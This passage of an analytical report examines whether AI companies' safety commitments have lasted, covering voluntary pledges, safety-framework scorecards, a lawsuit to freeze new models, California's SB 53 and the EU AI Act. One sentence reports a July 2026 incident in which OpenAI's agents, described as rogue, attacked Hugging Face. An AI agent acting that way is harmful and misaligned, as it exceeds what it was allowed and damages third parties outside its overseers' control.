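A coalition can also grow by adding demands. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the 34 principles of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) range from keeping humans in charge to corporate accountability. The organisations behind the declaration range from a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, to the Congress of Christian Leaders and Pause AI. A longer list gives each partner something to care about, but a politician can then meet a few easy demands and ignore the rest. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* instead uses just two sentences, which leave open how much slower development should be and who would have to agree.

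Precise demands have not achieved much by themselves either. The pause letter specified an action, a minimum duration and a rough threshold, and the labs ignored it, as they later ignored the superintelligence statement.

### Has any campaign bound a company?

No frontier lab is known to have made a binding promise because of any of the texts in the table. The signatories could embarrass the companies but not compel them. The companies' leaders could also agree with the sentiment and say, often sincerely, that they couldn't act alone.

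The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring is the best example of one that did help to bind a company. Its supporters also wanted different things. Former employees worried about who would control AGI, while many of the Californian charities cared more about the fate of a huge charitable fortune. But they made the same narrow request, that two attorneys general use powers they already had. The campaign was only partly responsible for the resulting contract with California, since Musk's lawsuit was also putting pressure on OpenAI.

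Campaigners have also worked through legislatures. The advocacy group Encode co-sponsored a 2025 California law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The law is much weaker than a pause, but a company that breaks it can be fined.

More recently, on 12 November 2026, four groups asked a California judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), one plaintiff accuses the companies of spreading bioweapons and cyberattacks. The plaintiffs include Public Citizen, a consumer group with roots on the left; the Alliance for Secure AI, founded by a former organiser of the conservative Tea Party movement; and the Heat Initiative,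 which campaigns for children's safety online.

They sued under California's law against unfair business practices, so they had to agree on a legal claim and a remedy, but not on their main reason for worrying about AI. A win would bind all five companies, which would answer the objection that no company can realistically stop alone. But such an order would be extraordinary for a single state judge to issue, and the case was only weeks old in early December.

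Anthropic announced its pause on general releases 18 days after the groups filed the suit and 12 days after the Future of Life Institute promoted the statement against it. The pressure may have helped, but Amodei had been calling for slower development since September. No plaintiff or signatory can stop Anthropic from ending the pause at any time.

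## Which kinds of commitment have lasted across companies?

The disputes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google drew attention because something went wrong, so they may give too gloomy a picture of safety commitments in general. Several groups of researchers have tried to get a fairer picture by scoring many companies against the same list of promises. Most of these scores measure what companies write, which is easier to check than what they do.

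### The promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to report publicly on what the models could do, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

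*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

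The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 questions out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. On securing model weights the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual companies' scores.)

A company that scored zero for securing its model weights may still have protected them. The companies had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments, and a company that guards its weights well has good reason not to disclose how. Earning a point also doesn't prove good conduct. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

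Every question also counted equally. OpenAI did not get the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, in a period when it dissolved two safety teams, and it lost just as much for not describing the appropriate uses of its model.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which is also a way to advertise them. The seven original signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that suited the commitments. If so, many of the high scores come from promises that required little change, and those scores don't show what a company would do if keeping a promise became expensive.

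The commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies remained in place after it left office, even though President Biden's executive order on AI was rescinded. Nobody had arranged to monitor the commitments, so there was little to gain by revoking them.

### What the safety frameworks promise

The nonprofit SaferAI examined the wording of companies' policies more closely in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored 34%, OpenAI's 33% and the median one 18%. A framework combining the best answer from the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company,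 which came third with 24%.

Most of the frameworks describe pausing with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company that says only that it "may consider" pausing can't break that commitment by continuing. Executives also usually make the final decision, as they do at Anthropic. OpenAI's framework lets its leaders accept whatever risk remains after safeguards.

Few companies described anyone inside who could resist those executives. Only Anthropic gave a detailed account of a senior officer responsible for the framework, and only OpenAI and the Korean company Naver described a board committee with a clear duty to oversee AI risk. Seven of the 12 frameworks did not mention internal audits. Stelling and colleagues point out that banks and nuclear operators have used such arrangements for decades, so AI companies wouldn't have to invent them.

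xAI and Google DeepMind rewrote their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both new versions were looser in places. xAI's draft of February 2025 said what the company "would" do, while the final version that August mostly said what it "may" do. The draft also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's limits on hacking ability, and the August version no longer contained them. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". It also removed the mention of a doubling of the historical pace of progress from its threshold for automated research.

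Neither company gave a clear justification for these changes, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause. An explanation lets outsiders dispute the reasons, but it doesn't keep the promise in force.

Google DeepMind's new version also let the company defend a release by arguing that it added little risk beyond that of competitors' models. Meta's framework has a similar effect, since its strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues warn that if one company lowers its standards, such wording lowers the baseline for the others. For example, if two companies take turns releasing a model 10% riskier than the other's latest, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1^10), even though neither company ever exceeds its rival's risk by more than 10%.

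### Scores from 2026

The SaferAI scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, but the latest large comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers it. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI failed.

The institute campaigns against these companies' race to superintelligence, and one reviewer runs Encode, which co-sponsored California's AI safety law. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check how much any reviewer influenced the average.

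Anthropic's overall score was 2.66, compared with 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), even though the company had dropped its best-known promise in between. The comparison is rough because the institute changed some of its indicators over that year, but a total made up of 37 indicators can easily hide the loss of one important commitment.

The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making the pledge depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

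Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg give quite different reasons for building AI, yet their companies loosened the same kind of promise within about a year and a half. This is good evidence that competition was a cause, because if motives had determined the outcome, at least one of the four companies should have kept its promise. The companies may also have copied each other. By October 2024, Anthropic's policy included an exception that applied if rivals were careless, which gave the others a respectable model to follow.

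The index describes a similar retreat by all four companies from their bans on military work, although there Anthropic stopped short of unrestricted use.

### From published policy to legal duty

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American state law to make such frameworks legally binding. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, presents it in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, they must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Violations can include making a false or misleading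 statement and, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, failing to publish or update the framework.

A company can still change almost anything in its framework without anyone's approval. Under California's SB 53, it must review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to National Law Review. It must also publish a justification, so unexplained edits like those xAI and Google DeepMind made in 2025 would now be unlawful in California. But a company that gives its reasons may raise a threshold, remove a safeguard or drop a promise to pause. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after SB 53 took effect.

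Companies can also decide how much to put in the binding document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than its Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer can therefore limit the document that a court might read to modest promises and keep its ambitious ones in a voluntary policy.

The penalties give companies a reason to promise less, because each extra promise gives them another way to break the law. The penalties are also small. Anthropic has committed to pay suppliers about $8 million an hour over the year after September 2026, so the maximum fine for one violation would equal less than eight minutes of those payments. A lawsuit would hurt the company's reputation more than its finances.

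*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, dropping some of its safety and liability provisions. Late changes also narrowed which employees the law protects if they report a danger, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The narrower protection directly affects enforcement, because the attorney general will often depend on employees to learn that a company has ignored its own framework.

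SB 53 did not cover a serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener called the omission a mistake. He had written a stronger bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 before signing the narrower SB 53.

Other states have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those of New York and Illinois. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices about how to apply its law to matter well beyond the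 state because other governments are watching.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. A signatory can choose many of its own thresholds, but it would break the code if it cut its framework to a few vague sentences. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, so a company with $50 billion in revenue would risk a fine of $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

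Parts of the EU system have been slow to start. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had named both of the national authorities the AI Act requires. The delay matters less for frontier labs because the EU's AI Office supervises the largest models directly.

Rost also rates six systems of AI oversight on accountability. US regulation of medical devices does well because the FDA can examine a product before it goes on sale and recall it afterwards. The AI companies' voluntary commitments fail because nobody outside the companies can demand an explanation or impose consequences. Although these are one person's ratings, the comparison helps in judging SB 53, which gives California reports about a dangerous model but no power to keep it off the market.

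By early December 2026, neither California nor the EU was known to have fined a frontier lab for breaking the lab's own framework. But the laws have had some effect. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though it thought the new versions still had "weak teeth". CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator have proposed "speed limits" on AI development, so Bonta evidently wants more power than he has.

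### The case histories side by side

The table brings together the main commitments from the histories of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| Commitment | Form | Who could change it | Who could enforce it | What it cost to keep | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would help a careful rival (2018) | Public statement | OpenAI | Nobody outside | Leaving the race | Never invoked |
| OpenAI's cap on investors' profits (2019) | Investment terms | OpenAI and its investors | The nonprofit and attorneys general | Access to large investments | Dropped in October 2025 |
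| Nonprofit control of OpenAI (2015) | Charter, later also a contract and share right | The nonprofit's board, with attorneys general watching | Attorneys general | The simpler company investors wanted | Kept |
| OpenAI directors' power to dismiss the chief executive | Bylaws | The board | The directors | Nearly the whole staff | Used in 2023 and reversed in five days |
| A fifth of OpenAI's computing power for safety research (2023) | Public statement | Management | Nobody outside | Scarce chips | Reportedly not delivered |
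| Independent check on any OpenAI claim to have built AGI (2025) | Contract with Microsoft | Both companies together | Either company | Uncertainty over payments | Dropped after six months |
| Anthropic's promise to pause (2023) | Company policy | The board | Nobody outside | Possibly years of development | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's limits on Pentagon use (2026) | Company position | Management | Nobody outside | Government business | Kept so far |
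| Google's pledge against AI weapons (2018) | Company policy | Management | Nobody outside, though staff could protest | Defence contracts | Deleted in February 2025 |
| DeepMind's ethics board (2014) | Condition of sale | Google and DeepMind's founders | The founders, in theory | Some of Google's control | Filled mostly with Google executives |
| Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors (2023) | Share right | Perhaps the founders and staff together | Trustees and very large shareholders | Nothing yet | In place, untested |
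| OpenAI's foundation can halt a release (2025) | Contract and share right | The foundation, after notice to California | California | Unknown | In place, no known use |

Nine of the 12 commitments became costly to keep. Only the nonprofit's control of OpenAI and Anthropic's limits on Pentagon use have survived.

**Outside enforcement.** The attorneys general of California and Delaware had power over both the profit cap and the nonprofit's control, and they reviewed both in the same restructuring. They insisted on the nonprofit's control but let the cap go, which suggests that an outside enforcer protects only the promises it cares about. One of these two commitments survived, compared with one of the seven costly commitments that had no disinterested enforcer. The difference could easily be chance, because both enforceable commitments came from a single negotiation.

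**Narrow wording.** Exact terms did not preserve the profit cap, the agreement with Microsoft or the promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, but they made it easier for outsiders to notice when a company had abandoned or missed its target. Anthropic's limits on Pentagon use are very narrow in scope, which made them easier to keep. They also protect less, since they are all that remains of a much wider ban on military use.

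Even those limits are hard to check. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, journalists asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. A company's commitment can hold as written even when the company cannot see what its customer is doing.

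**A high bar to amendment.** Needing a second company's consent did not save the agreement with Microsoft, because Microsoft wanted the change. The attorneys general, who did not want it, preserved the nonprofit's control. This fits Tsebelis's point about vetoes. Requiring many signatures gives little protection if everyone who must sign has shares in the company.

Anthropic's leaders dropped the promise to pause and refused the Pentagon's terms within weeks of each other, so a motive they all shared cannot by itself explain both outcomes. At OpenAI, the nonprofit kept control after executives bargained with state officials who wanted quite different things, so shared motives weren't necessary for that commitment to last. Motive still helps explain which limit Anthropic chose to defend, since OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating for the terms it had turned down.

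A company could keep either of the two commitments that lasted and still compete. A long pause, a cap on profits or a large transfer of chips to safety research would each have made it harder to keep up with competitors. This pattern suggests that competition explains durability better than motive does, but Google is an exception. It could easily have afforded to do without weapons work, and it deleted its pledge anyway.

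This judgement also relies partly on hindsight. The nonprofit's control looks easy to keep now because investors accepted it. In 2024 OpenAI argued that investors might not accept it, and if the company had won that argument, the same commitment would appear in the table as too hard to keep.

The results also depend on the date of the comparison. In mid-2024, Google's weapons pledge and OpenAI's profit cap would both have counted as lasting commitments. Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months, while OpenAI's contract with California is only about 13 months old and Anthropic's refusal is newer. The table also omits any promises that companies kept quietly, because journalists and courts had no reason to investigate them.

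The three untested commitments could change these conclusions most if they are tested. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI foundation's power to halt a release both have stronger legal forms than most of the promises that failed. OpenAI's offer to help a careful rival has the weakest legal form of the three and would require the greatest sacrifice. It has lasted more than eight years, longer than Google's pledge, because OpenAI has never declared that any rival qualifies.
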